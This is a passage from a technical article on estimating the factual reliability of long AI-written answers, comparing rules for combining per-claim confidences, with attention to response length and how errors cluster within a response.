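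The two tests can give opposite results. For the 20-claim response, a confidence of 0.95 equals the expected fraction true, but as a forecast that the score will certainly be 0.95, it would be wrong 62% of the time. A low response-level ECE in such studies therefore shows that average confidence tracks the average fraction true, but not how often responses are free of errors.

In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) call a model calibrated if people who read its long answers can make calibrated forecasts about related questions. They first trained Llama 2 7B to include statements such as "I estimate a 30% chance of..." in its answers, then used reinforcement learning to reward answers that led a reader to calibrated forecasts. In both automated and human tests, the model was significantly better calibrated than versions trained only for factual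 accuracy, and about as accurate. This approach doesn't require defining a correct response, but the result depends on which questions the readers answer.

### Why claim and response error rates diverge

OpenAI's error rates per claim and per response do not always move together. Its GPT-5 chart also gives the average number of correct claims per response. If the claim error rate is pooled over all responses, readers can use these two figures to calculate the average number of claims per response and how many are wrong.

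| Model | Claims per response | Share of claims wrong | Wrong claims per response | Responses with a major error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7.8 | 12.9% | 1.01 | 20.6% |
| o3 | 8.8 | 12.7% | 1.12 | 22.0% |
| gpt-5-main | 6.5 | 9.6% | 0.63 | 11.6% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 7.5 | 4.5% | 0.34 | 4.8% |

o3's claims were slightly more accurate than GPT-4o's, but a larger share of its responses contained a major error. It made about one more claim per response, which gave it more chances to be wrong. With gpt-5-main, length had the opposite effect. Its claim error rate was 26% lower than GPT-4o's, while its rate of responses with a major error was 44% lower. It made fewer claims, so the number of wrong claims per response fell by 38%. The number of correct claims fell too, from 6.8 to 5.9, a loss that neither error rate records.

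In later models, too, accuracy improved more per claim than per response. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4*, that model's claims were 33% less likely to be false than GPT-5.2's, but its responses were only 18% less likely to contain any error. The gap was wider for the next model, GPT-5.5. OpenAI reports that its claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's but that its responses contained an error only 3% less often, which OpenAI attributes to GPT-5.5 making more claims per response. The 23% figure is ambiguous. Taken literally, it requires that at most 81% of GPT-5.4's claims were correct, so OpenAI may mean that 23% fewer claims were false.

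A modest increase in response length would produce such a gap. Suppose that a model makes ten claims per response, that 10% of its claims are false, and that errors are independent. About 65% of its responses then contain an error. If a new model has 23% fewer false claims, or 7.7%, and writes responses of the same length, about 55% of its responses contain an error, a relative drop of 15%. This drop is smaller than 23% because many responses that lose one error still contain another. If the new model's responses also grow to an average of about 12.5 claims, about 63% contain an error, a relative drop of only 3% from the original model.

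The share of responses containing an error also depends on how errors are spread across responses. If 100 responses of ten claims each contain 50 false claims, the claim error rate is 5%. Half the responses contain an error if each false claim is in a different response, but only 5% do if the false claims fill five responses. At o3's claim error rate, about 70% of responses of its average length would contain an error of some kind if errors were independent. The measured rate of 22.0% is much lower, but it counts only major errors, so the difference does not show how much o3's errors cluster.

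OpenAI's documents are hard to compare because both the prompts and which errors count have changed. For GPT-5.2, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) keeps the GPT-5 approach of using typical prompts and counting only major errors in the response-level rate. The figures for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 count any error and come from conversations that users had flagged for mistakes. In the original GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI reports the response-level rate for flagged conversations and whether the model repeats the flagged error, but no claim-level rate. The GPT-6 Astra card uses the same two measures.

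OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an August update that came between those two cards, gives both the share of claims with an error and the share of responses with at least one. It covers three sets of difficult prompts: fact-heavy conversations, flagged conversations, and medical, legal and financial questions. On all three, the updated GPT-5.6 Sol had factual error rates roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant. Both rates use the same prompts and count any factual error, so they are easier to compare with each other than the two rates for GPT-5.

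Flagged conversations also tend to make a new model look better than it is. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *GPT 5.5* that they are cases where earlier models had already failed, which should give any successor a small advantage. Outsiders have limited means of checking the size of such effects. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy said in Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) that the Astra card does not always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations.

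## Rules for combining claim confidences into one number

After rating every claim in a response, a system still needs a rule for combining those ratings into one confidence for the whole response. Some rules estimate a particular reading of "correct", while others don't exactly match any reading. The table shows the results of applying seven rules to the five claims about Ilse Varnholt (confidences 0.98, 0.95, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.50) and to a biography four times as long with the same mix of confidences.

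| Rule | Formula | 5 claims | 20 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | (p₁ + … + pₙ) / n | 0.846 | 0.846 |
| Importance-weighted mean | Σ wᵢpᵢ / Σ wᵢ | 0.888 | 0.888 |
| Product | p₁ × … × pₙ | 0.377 | 0.020 |
| Geometric mean | (p₁ × … × pₙ)^(1/n) | 0.823 | 0.823 |
| Minimum | smallest pᵢ | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Rank-weighted mean | Σ wᵣp₍ᵣ₎ / Σ wᵣ | 0.779 | 0.769 |
| Mean after removal | mean of every pᵢ above a threshold | 0.933 | 0.933 |

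Here n is the number of claims, pᵢ is the confidence in claim i, and p₍ᵣ₎ is the r-th lowest confidence. The importance weights are 3 for Varnholt's profession, 2 each for the doctorate and the garden, and 1 each for Odense and the year of death. The rank weights run from n for the lowest confidence down to 1 for the highest. The removal threshold is 0.60.

For any response, the product of the claim confidences is at most their minimum, which is at most their geometric mean, which is at most their arithmetic mean.

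### Why the mean does not need independence

The mean estimates the expected fraction true. To see why, let yᵢ be 1 if claim i is true and 0 if it is false, and let qᵢ be the true probability of claim i. The fraction true is (y₁ + … + yₙ) / n. The expected value of a sum equals the sum of the expected values, even when the terms depend on one another, and the expected value of yᵢ is qᵢ. Therefore

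E[fraction true] = (E[y₁] + … + E[yₙ]) / n = (q₁ + … + qₙ) / n.

The product estimates the all-true probability, which follows a different formula:

The probability that every claim in an answer is true is the product of each claim's probability given that all earlier claims are true: P(all true) = P(y₁ = 1) × P(y₂ = 1 | y₁ = 1) × … × P(yₙ = 1 | all earlier claims true), where n is the number of claims and yᵢ = 1 means that claim i is true.

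The probability that all n claims are true is the probability of the first claim, q₁, multiplied by the probability of each later claim given that the earlier ones are true. If the claims are independent, these later factors equal q₂ to qₙ. Otherwise, the product of q₁ to qₙ can be too high or too low. For example, if two claims each have a probability of 0.50, the product is 0.25, but the probability that both are true is 0.50 if each is true whenever the other is, and 0 if they contradict each other.

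| Relation between the two claims | Expected fraction true | All-true probability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both true or both false | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Independent | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Exactly one true | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 |

The proof uses true probabilities, but a model's confidences are only estimates of them. The mean is off by the average error in the confidences, so overestimates and underestimates can cancel. In a product, errors in the same direction compound. If 20 independent claims each have a true probability of 0.95 and a model rates each one 0.97, the mean is too high by only 0.02, but the product is 0.54 instead of 0.36.

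The mean stays level as a response grows, provided the new claims are as reliable as the old ones.

### Weighting claims by importance

The plain mean gives Varnholt's year of death one-fifth of the weight, whatever the user asked. If the question was "When did Ilse Varnholt die?", an evaluator might give that claim a weight of 5 and each of the others a weight of 1. The importance-weighted mean would then be 0.69, compared with a plain mean of 0.85. The weighted mean estimates the expected share of the total weight that belongs to true claims. The proof for the plain mean still applies, as long as the weights do not depend on which claims turn out to be true.

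In *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) show that a crucial error can have little effect on an unweighted score. They collected long responses to 6,733 questions and had a language model falsify the most important piece of information in each response. FActScore, which weights claims equally, fell by about 5% to 7%. Responses to questions with a single answer averaged 22 claims, so one false claim lowers the fraction of true claims by less than 0.05.

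Wanner and colleagues had a language model label each claim vital, okay or less important to the question, without considering whether it was true. About four of the 22 claims were vital. One error among four claims lowers their average by about 0.25, which is much easier to notice than the effect of one error among all 22. They also propose a response-level measure that records whether any vital claim is wrong. To estimate this measure from confidences, a system would have to multiply the vital claims' confidences, assuming independence, instead of averaging them.

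Weights can also come from other responses. *MAD-Fact* (2025) has several strong models answer the same question and gives a claim more weight when more of their answers mention it. *Beyond Precision* (2026) weights the facts that a good response should contain by relevance and salience, so leaving out an important fact lowers the score more. All three works use importance to grade factuality, not to combine confidences. A system that uses their weights to combine confidences should check calibration against a factuality score with the same weights.

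Importance weights also limit the effect of padding. In the earlier example of 15 safe claims added to five, if each added claim has a tenth of the weight of an original claim, the score is 0.85 instead of 0.95.

Some weighting schemes reduce to the plain mean. Luo, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *AGSC*, sort the statements in a response into overlapping themes, average the uncertainty within each theme, and weight each theme by its size. Averaging divides by a theme's size and weighting multiplies by it, so the sizes cancel. Because each statement's shares across the themes add up to 1, the result is the plain mean over all statements. But in their tests with GPT-4.1-mini on LongFact, a set of questions on varied topics, removing the themes weakened the correlation with factuality from 0.37 to 0.20. The published formulas cannot explain that difference, so the two versions they tested must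 have differed in some other way.

### Product, geometric mean and minimum

The product of the claim confidences, like the probability that every claim is true, falls with each claim that is less than certain. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which trains models on the product or the minimum, gives the example of ten claims at 0.80, whose product is 0.11.

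The geometric mean is the n-th root of the product of n claim confidences. Taking the root removes the effect of length, so the result stays level as a response grows with the same mix of claims. For five claims whose confidences multiply to 0.377, the geometric mean is 0.823, which is the confidence each claim would need to give the same product if all were equal. It is not the probability that every claim is true, and it equals the expected fraction of true claims (the arithmetic mean) only when all the confidences are equal. The difference between the two means is largest when one confidence is very low. For 19 claims at 0.95 and one at 0.01, the arithmetic mean is 0.90 and the geometric mean is 0.76.

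A single confidence of zero makes both the product and the geometric mean zero, however high the other confidences are. This can easily happen when a system scores a claim by counting how many resampled responses support it. A true but obscure detail may appear in none of ten new responses, so a count of zero does not mean that a claim is certainly false. Systems that use either rule therefore need to set a minimum score slightly above zero.

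The minimum rule uses the lowest claim confidence as the confidence for the whole response. If it is not known how the claims depend on each other, their confidences give only a range for the probability that all of them are true, and the minimum is the top of that range. The minimum does not depend on how many claims are doubtful, so a response whose lowest confidence is 0.50 scores 0.50 whether one claim or twenty have that confidence.

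Adding a claim to a response can lower the minimum confidence but never raise it. If confidences are spread evenly between 0.50 and 1, the expected minimum is 0.58 for five claims and 0.52 for 24, while the expected mean is 0.75 in both cases. The minimum is also sensitive to noise, because the lowest score in a long list often belongs to a claim the scoring method underrated.

### Rank weights and removed claims

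A rank-weighted mean weights each claim by its rank in the order of confidence. Equal weights give the plain mean, and putting all the weight on the lowest confidence gives the minimum. With the weights in the opening table, the result is the average of the lower confidence in every pair of claims, including each claim paired with itself. For longer biographies with the same mix of confidences, this average levels off at about 0.765. A system can use the result to rank responses, but it is not the probability of any standard kind of correctness, and turning it into a calibrated probability requires separate data.

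If a system deletes every claim rated 0.60 or lower, it removes Varnholt's year of death, and the mean confidence rises from 0.846 to 0.933. If the confidences are accurate and the rewrite adds no new claims, 0.933 is the expected fraction of true claims in the shortened biography, not in the original.

If a system removes every claim whose confidence is not above a threshold and averages the rest, the average is always above the threshold. For example, a response with one claim at 0.90 and nine at 0.30 would score 0.90 after the nine were removed. If no claim passes, there is nothing to average. Removing claims can make responses more accurate, but a system that reports the new score should also report how much it removed.

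### Averaging on long factual answers

Bouchard and colleagues' method splits a response into sentences or claims, scores each one, and combines the scores. They tested the mean, the geometric mean, the minimum and a rank-weighted mean as combining rules on responses from five models: Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Pro, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and Llama-4-Maverick-17B.

For the scoring stage, they compared the resampling, network and self-rating methods already described with two others. One finds the sentence in each new response that is most similar to the original sentence and compares the two. The other turns a claim or sentence into a question, has a model answer it several times, and measures how well the answers agree.

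One dataset asks for biographies of 500 people. The other, built for the study, has 400 questions about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. These questions cover the 100 subjects in each category with the longest Wikipedia articles, so the results may not hold for obscure subjects. The biographies averaged 22 to 24 claims, depending on the model, and the science and geography answers averaged 25 to 32. Gemini-2.5-Flash split the responses into claims and checked each one against Wikipedia. It marked 65% to 79% of claims as supported.

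Few of the claim confidences were well calibrated. Fourteen ways of scoring claims, each tested on five models and two datasets, gave 140 ECE values, and only three were below 0.10. Two of those came from models rating their own claims. The average probability that a new response implies the claim was slightly worse calibrated on the science and geography questions than on biographies, with ECEs of 0.14 to 0.17.

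To test response confidence, Bouchard and colleagues averaged each response's claim scores and correlated the average with the share of its claims that Wikipedia supports. The table gives the range of Pearson correlations across the five models for two claim-based methods and two methods that compare whole responses.

| Method | Biographies | Science and geography |
|---|---|---|
| Claims: probability that new responses imply the claim | 0.56 to 0.73 | 0.09 to 0.50 |
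| Claims: lack of contradiction between answers to a question about the claim | 0.36 to 0.61 | 0.37 to 0.61 |
| Whole responses: similarity of wording and meaning (BERTScore) | 0.54 to 0.67 | −0.22 to 0.21 |
| Whole responses: lack of contradiction | 0.18 to 0.45 | 0.24 to 0.62 |

The method that ranked claims best did not always rank responses best. On the science and geography questions, the probability that new responses imply a claim had a claim-level AUROC of 0.67 to 0.72, against 0.55 to 0.59 for the question method. But when scores were averaged over each response, the question method's averages correlated more strongly with factuality for all five models. This is probably because averaging discards the differences between claims in the same response. A method may be good at finding the false claims within each response, but that doesn't help it rank responses if their averages are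 similar.

Of the four ways of combining scores, simple averaging worked best overall. The geometric mean and the rank-weighted mean did better in roughly one-fifth of the combinations of model and scoring method. The minimum did notably worse, lowering the Pearson correlation by 0.10 to 0.17 on average.

Bouchard and colleagues define a response's factuality as the average of its claim labels, which favours averaging the claim confidences. If those confidences were the true probabilities, their mean would be the expected value of the response's factuality, and no other rule could correlate with it more strongly. The minimum is meant for finding responses with a weak claim. For the response with 19 claims at 0.95 and one at 0.01, the minimum of 0.01 is a bad estimate of the fraction of claims that are true but a good warning that the response contains an error. Bouchard and colleagues suggest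 that the minimum may be preferable in high-risk uses, where any unsupported claim matters.

The data would also have made it difficult to test the all-true probability. GPT-4o's biographies averaged 24 claims, and 79% of its claims had support. The product of 24 confidences that average 0.79 cannot exceed 0.79²⁴, or 0.0035. Unless errors were concentrated in a minority of responses, almost no response would have had support for every claim.

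Correlation does not measure calibration. A response confidence that was always 0.30 too low would correlate with factuality just as well as a correct one. The study measures calibration for claims and sentences but not for whole responses, so it supports averaging claim confidences to rank responses by the fraction of their claims that are true, but it doesn't show that the average is a calibrated response confidence.

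Bakman and colleagues also found that averaging worked better than taking the minimum or maximum, but they were combining scores from several questions about the same claim, not scores for different claims.

### When every claim has to be true

Multiplying claim confidences works better when one false claim means failure. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) estimates whether an AI agent, a system that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks, has completed its task. A language model splits "the agent succeeded" into claims that must all be true, such as "the reported bug has been resolved" and "no new defects were introduced". It then rates each claim using the record of the agent's actions, and the system multiplies the ratings. Each benchmark's automatic checks determine whether the agent actually succeeded.

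King and colleagues compared several rules on the same claim ratings from the model Qwen-3.8 27B. The ratings covered two sets of tasks, one involving business software and the other involving synthetic programming problems.

| Rule | ECE, business | AUROC, business | ECE, programming | AUROC, programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Geometric mean | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
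| Minimum | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| Product | 0.13 | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.55 |

On the business tasks, the product had by far the lowest calibration error of these four rules, and the mean had the highest. Predicting the fraction of true claims would favour the opposite order, because a task can fail even when most of the agent's claims are true. However, the product was slightly worse at ranking successes above failures, and on the programming tasks no rule ranked them much better than chance.

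These results do not show that the claims were independent, because two errors can cancel. The product will usually be too low if claims about a task tend to be true together, and too high if the ratings are too high. How well these errors cancel depends on the model giving the ratings. In the main test on business tasks, where agents succeeded 39% of the time, the average product was 0.39 with Qwen's ratings but only 0.15 with GPT-5.6 Sol's. The ECE was 0.13 with Qwen and 0.24 with GPT-5.6 Sol.

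Multiplying claim confidences can give a successful task too low a score, as happened in two cases. In one, an agent had to enrol an employee in health insurance. The system rated each main step between 0.93 and 0.96, but multiplying these ratings with those of the remaining claims brought the final confidence down to 0.58. In the other, the agent made a mistake and then corrected it. The system did not account for the correction and rated one claim 0.10, so the final confidence was only 0.08. Because the ratings are visible, a person could trace the low score to that claim and overrule it.

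### Scoring the whole response directly

A system can also skip the claims and score the whole response at once, most simply by asking a model for one number. In the main tests by King and colleagues, Qwen's direct ratings had ECEs of 0.18, 0.49 and 0.41 on programming, business and general-skill tasks, while multiplying its claim ratings gave 0.09, 0.13 and 0.11. On the data used to develop the method, a single rating given after the model had listed the claims and evidence had an ECE of 0.35, against 0.10 for the product, so listing the claims was not enough to produce the improvement. On the programming tasks in the main tests, however, direct ratings were better at ranking, with an AUROC of 0.66 against 0.57.

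Another direct score is sequence probability, the probability that the model assigned to its own text, which is tiny for long answers. For 100 tokens at 0.95 each, it is 0.006. It measures how likely the model was to choose those exact words, so a true statement can score low because there are many other ways to word it. King and colleagues found that sequence probabilities for an agent's actions were close to zero on all three benchmarks. The resulting ECEs of 0.73, 0.39 and 0.49 were the agents' success rates, because ECE measures the gap between confidence and success rate, and confidence was near zero.

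Taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities removes this automatic decline, but the result may still carry little information. For the agent's last action on the programming tasks, the geometric mean had an ECE of 0.10, almost as good as the product of the claim ratings, but its AUROC was 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. The scores clustered near the overall success rate, much like a constant forecast. In tests by Bouchard and colleagues, the same kind of score had a correlation with the factuality of biographies of 0.56 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.47 for GPT-4o, but only 0.03 for both Gemini models.

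Comparing whole responses with one another is more competitive. On biographies, BERTScore came within 0.01 of the claim-based probability of implication for GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, but was 0.12 to 0.15 behind for the other three models. On the science and geography questions, the lack of contradiction between whole responses gave the best result of any method for GPT-4o-mini. Luo and colleagues also found that the better approach varied by model. For biographies by GPT-4.1-mini, comparing claims had a correlation of 0.57 with factuality, against 0.50 for a method that compares the meanings of whole responses. For Llama 3 70B, the figures were 0.24 and 0.30. (The original correlations are negative because the methods measure uncertainty.)

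Direct scores sometimes match or beat combined claim scores at ranking responses, and they can take less compute. But they don't identify which claim a reader should doubt or a system should remove.

### How response length distorts comparisons

A useless confidence score can look informative when both the score and the grader's errors depend on response length. Suppose half of a model's responses are short and half are long, and half of each group are correct. A score that is high for every short response and low for every long one has a true AUROC of 0.50. But if the grader favours short responses, marking 70% of them correct and only 30% of the long ones, the same score has an AUROC of 0.70 against the grader's labels.

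*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this result. Grading errors that are unrelated to the confidence score do not systematically favour any method. But if the errors and the score both depend on a shared factor, such as length, the measured AUROC is biased and can rank methods in the wrong order.

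Researchers tested eight confidence methods with seven ways of grading answers, on four models and four question-answering datasets. Changing only the grading method changed which confidence methods ranked highest. Word-overlap scores such as ROUGE-L, in the version that penalises extra words, tended to favour short answers. Response length alone was a competitive confidence score under these and similar grading methods, but it ranked last when language models graded the answers.

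Santilli and colleagues also had four human annotators grade each of 450 answers. Language-model graders agreed best with the annotators. Santilli and colleagues recommend using such graders after checking them against human judgements, but warn that using the same model to grade answers and produce confidence scores could introduce another shared bias. The experiments used questions with a single answer, so the size of the effect may differ for responses with dozens of claims.

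Under the all-true reading, length is a legitimate signal because longer responses are more likely to contain a false claim. If claims are independent and each has a 0.95 chance of being true, a five-claim response is entirely true 77% of the time and a 20-claim response 36% of the time. A score based only on length would therefore rank such responses correctly more often than chance, even with perfect labels. The expected fraction of true claims is 0.95 for both responses, so length doesn't help predict it. To separate the effect of length from information about individual claims, an evaluator can include length as a baseline and compare methods among responses with similar numbers of claims. If the product beats the mean on a mixed set but not among responses of the same length, its advantage comes from counting claims, not from better information about which ones are true.

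## Errors that occur together in one response

Multiplying the confidences of individual claims gives the probability that all of them are true only if the claims are independent, and claims in the same response usually aren't. If a model has confused Ilse Varnholt with another botanist, the home town, doctorate, Aarhus post and year of death it gives for her may all be wrong. If it has identified her correctly, most of them are probably right.

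One mistaken premise can make a whole response wrong. In *IUQ*, Fan, Duan and Xu (2026) give the example of a model that gets a person's profession wrong and then invents a career to match. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) describes a similar case, in which an expert asked a research question about "BVI noise", where BVI stands for blade-vortex interaction. The system expanded BVI as "Boundary Value Problem" and discussed the wrong physics.

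An obscure topic has a similar effect without any single mistake behind it, because a model that knows little about a subject is more likely to be wrong about each detail. Early errors can also cause later ones, since a model writes each word on the basis of the text so far. Researchers call this snowballing. (Claims can also be linked by logic, as when one implies another.)

### How far the all-true probability can move

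Claim probabilities alone don't fix the all-true probability, but they do limit it. Let pᵢ be the probability that claim i is true.

1. Whenever all the claims are true, claim i is true. The all-true probability therefore cannot exceed any pᵢ, so it is at most the smallest of them.
2. The probability that at least one claim is false is at most the sum of the separate probabilities of error, (1 − p₁) + … + (1 − pₙ). The all-true probability is therefore at least 1 minus that sum, or zero if the sum is more than 1.

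Together these give

max(0, 1 − Σ(1 − pᵢ)) ≤ P(all true) ≤ min(pᵢ).

Maurice Fréchet derived these limits, known as the Fréchet bounds, in 1935. For ten claims at 0.95, the bounds are 0.50 and 0.95. The earlier example of 100 ten-claim responses with 50 false claims reaches the lower bound if every false claim is in a different response, and the upper bound if the false claims fill five responses.

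| Response | Lower bound | If independent | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten claims at 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Ten claims at 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Twenty claims at 0.95 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.95 |
| Varnholt's biography | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.50 |

When errors are rare, independent errors seldom coincide, so the product of the confidences is close to the lower bound on the probability that all claims are true. Clustered errors can therefore raise that probability far above the product, while errors that coincide less often than independent ones can lower it only slightly.

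### One mistake behind many errors

A simple example shows how a shared cause produces this clustering. Suppose a model writes ten claims about a person. With probability 0.9 it identifies the right person, and each claim is then true with probability 0.99. Otherwise it identifies the wrong person, and each claim is true with probability 0.59, since some details fit both people. The claims are independent given which person the model identifies.

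Suppose each response contains ten claims. In 90% of responses, each claim is independently true with probability 0.99, and in the other 10%, with probability 0.59. Across all responses, the probability that a given claim is true is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.59 = 0.95. The probability that all ten claims in a response are true is 0.9 × 0.99¹⁰ + 0.1 × 0.59¹⁰ = 0.81, compared with 0.95¹⁰ = 0.60 if errors were independent across all claims.

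| | Independent claims | Shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that each claim is true | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Expected fraction true | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Standard deviation of the fraction true | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| All-true probability | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Probability of four or more false claims | 0.001 | 0.064 |

The shared cause makes flawless responses more common, but also makes very bad ones about 60 times as common. A system that rated every claim 0.95 would be perfectly calibrated at the claim level in both columns. If it multiplied those ratings to get its confidence that the whole response was true, that confidence would be right for the independent claims and 0.21 too low for the claims with a shared cause.

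The within-response correlation, ρ, measures how strongly claims in the same response tend to be true or false together. For two claims that are each true with probability p, it is their covariance divided by p(1 − p). In this model the covariance comes entirely from the uncertainty about which person the model has in mind:

covariance = 0.9 × 0.1 × (0.99 − 0.59)² = 0.0144

ρ = 0.0144 / (0.95 × 0.05) = 0.30

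When two claims are equally likely to be true, ρ is also the difference between the probability of one claim when the other is true and its probability when the other is false. Suppose a fact-checker finds that one of the ten claims is false. The chance that the model had the wrong person rises from 0.10 to 0.82, and the probability of each remaining claim falls from 0.95 to 0.66. If the checked claim is true instead, the probability of each remaining claim rises to about 0.97, so ρ is 0.30.

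A single correlation does not determine the all-true probability. Suppose instead that with probability 0.30 a single draw decides whether all ten claims are true or all are false, and that otherwise the claims are independent. Each claim can still have a 0.95 probability of being true, and every pair still has a correlation of 0.30, but the all-true probability is only about 0.70. To estimate the all-true probability, a system needs a model of how errors cluster or data on how often whole responses are error-free.

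Better confidences can also remove the problem. If the system could tell which person the model was describing, it would rate each claim 0.99 in the good responses and 0.59 in the bad ones, and the products, 0.90 and 0.005, would both be correct. The product fails only because of correlation that the confidences don't account for. A score that falls for every claim about an obscure person already accounts for part of the clustering, so the raw correlation between truth values can overstate how wrong the product will be.

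### How many claims an evaluation really has

Correlation doesn't change the expected fraction true, but it makes the fraction vary more from one response to the next. Let v be the variance of one claim's truth value, which is p(1 − p), and let N be the number of claims. The variance of their sum consists of N variances of size v and N(N − 1) covariances of size ρv. Dividing by N² gives

Var(fraction true) = v[1 + (N − 1)ρ] / N.

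For the ten claims above, the variance is 0.0475 × (1 + 9 × 0.303) / 10 = 0.0177, and its square root is the 0.13 in the table. Without correlation, the standard deviation would shrink towards zero as a response grew longer, but with ρ at 0.30 it never falls below 0.12, because adding claims doesn't average out a mistake that affects all of them.

The factor in square brackets is called the design effect. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to Kish's 1965 work on surveys and applies it to tests of language models. Dividing the number of claims by the design effect gives the effective number of claims, which is the number of independent claims that would measure average accuracy with the same precision.

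Take an evaluation of 100 responses with 24 claims each, 80% of them true.

| Within-response correlation | Design effect | Effective number of claims | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2,400 | ±1.6 points |
| 0.10 | 3.3 | 727 | ±2.9 points |
| 0.30 | 7.9 | 304 | ±4.5 points |
| 1 | 24 | 100 | ±7.8 points |

At a correlation of 0.30, doubling the length of every response would raise the effective number of claims only from 304 to 318, while doubling the number of responses would raise it to 608. An evaluator with a fixed budget will therefore usually learn more by checking a few claims in each of many responses than by checking every claim in a few responses.

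Correlation between claims also makes calibration tests noisier. Suppose a model assigns a confidence of 0.80 to 200 claims, and each claim does have an 80% chance of being true. If the claims are independent, the share that turn out true typically differs from 0.80 by about 0.03. If they come from ten responses of 20 claims each, with a correlation of 0.30 between claims in the same response, the typical difference is about 0.07. ECE counts differences in either direction as calibration error, so a perfectly calibrated model can look badly calibrated on a small set of long responses.

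Evaluators can correct the margin of error without estimating ρ. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors. For every pair of items in the same group, this method multiplies their deviations from the average score, then adds the products to the usual calculation. If the claims in each response were all true or all false, each response would count as one observation. Evaluators can also estimate the margin of error by resampling whole responses instead of separate claims.

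*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) warns that using the effective number of claims in place of N in a binomial calculation gives only a rough approximation. Ten claims with a correlation of 0.30 have an effective number of 2.7, so the calculation puts the probability that all ten are true at 0.95 to the power 2.7, or 0.87, while the shared-cause model gives 0.81. The paper recommends a beta-binomial model instead, which lets the underlying accuracy vary from group to group. For these ten claims it gives 0.80, close to the shared-cause model but well above the 0.70 of the all-or-nothing example.

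### Measurements in factual prose

Few studies have measured how strongly errors cluster in factual prose, and the most relevant ones don't report ρ for all pairs of claims in a response. The closest is *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026), in which small Qwen3 models wrote answers on 401 topics. A Claude model with web search split the answers into claims and labelled each one supported or unsupported. Chakrabarti then compared the rate of unsupported claims after a supported claim with the rate after an unsupported one.

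| Model | Unsupported after a supported claim | Unsupported after an unsupported claim | Difference | Difference in mixed responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.44 | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.23 | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.21 |

The differences approximate the correlation between neighbouring claims. The last column covers only responses with both supported and unsupported claims, which is how Chakrabarti controls for topic difficulty. This excludes responses that are entirely right or entirely wrong, where clustering is strongest, so the column understates the total correlation.

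Chakrabarti emphasises the ratio between the two rates, which rises with model size from 1.28 to 2.85, and concludes that errors snowball faster in larger models. But the difference between the rates hardly changes from 1.7 billion parameters upwards, and the ratio keeps rising mainly because larger models make fewer errors after a correct claim. Because the design effect depends on the correlation, these data give no reason to expect it to grow above 1.7 billion parameters.

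Neighbouring claims are probably more alike in correctness than claims far apart. A second analysis by Chakrabarti helps estimate the correlation between any two claims in a response. It gives each response its own baseline accuracy and allows for the decline in accuracy from start to finish. For Qwen3-8B, the spread of these baselines implies a correlation of about 0.2 on the 401 topics and nearly 0.4 on a smaller set of biographies. Part of this correlation could come from the labels, since a search that finds little about an obscure subject may leave many true claims in the same response labelled unsupported.

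Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, found much less clustering in biographies by GPT-4o. They marked whether each claim was an error and correlated these marks with those of later claims in the same response. The correlation was about 0.1 for neighbouring claims and close to zero for claims further apart. But their formula measures each claim against the average of its own response, which removes differences between responses, such as one being mostly wrong and another entirely right. Applied to the shared-cause model above, it would find essentially no correlation, although ρ is 0.30. The low correlations are therefore evidence against strong effects from one claim to the next, but they provide little evidence about errors that share a cause, such as a wrong premise or an obscure topic.

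*The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) tested 16 models of up to 12 billion parameters on 600 prompts, each asking for five related facts. Accuracy on the next fact rose from 30% to 57% after four correct answers in a row and fell from 45% to 24% after three errors in a row. The paper describes this as momentum within the response. However, half the topics came from Wikipedia's most-viewed pages and half from its least-viewed. Four correct answers are a strong sign that the topic is a familiar one, so the fifth would be more likely to be correct even if the earlier answers had no influence on it.

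Based on these figures, a correlation of 0.2 to 0.4 seems realistic for small models writing about a mix of familiar and obscure subjects. Estimates for current frontier models are lacking. These models make fewer errors, but the error rate alone doesn't show whether those errors are scattered across responses or concentrated in a few.

### Does an early error cause later ones?

To find out whether one error leads to another, researchers have to change the earlier text and let the model continue, because errors can cluster without one causing another.

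Amit and colleagues studied errors that occur together using SALT, their benchmark of long outputs with exactly one correct answer. They first measured accuracy without intervening in the outputs. When 15% of the earlier units in an output were wrong, only about 50% of the later ones were right. The pattern appeared in most tasks, although models recovered better from mistakes when predicting the output of code. But this comparison mixes strong models with weak ones and easy prompts with hard ones, and a weak model on a hard prompt will make many errors both early and late.

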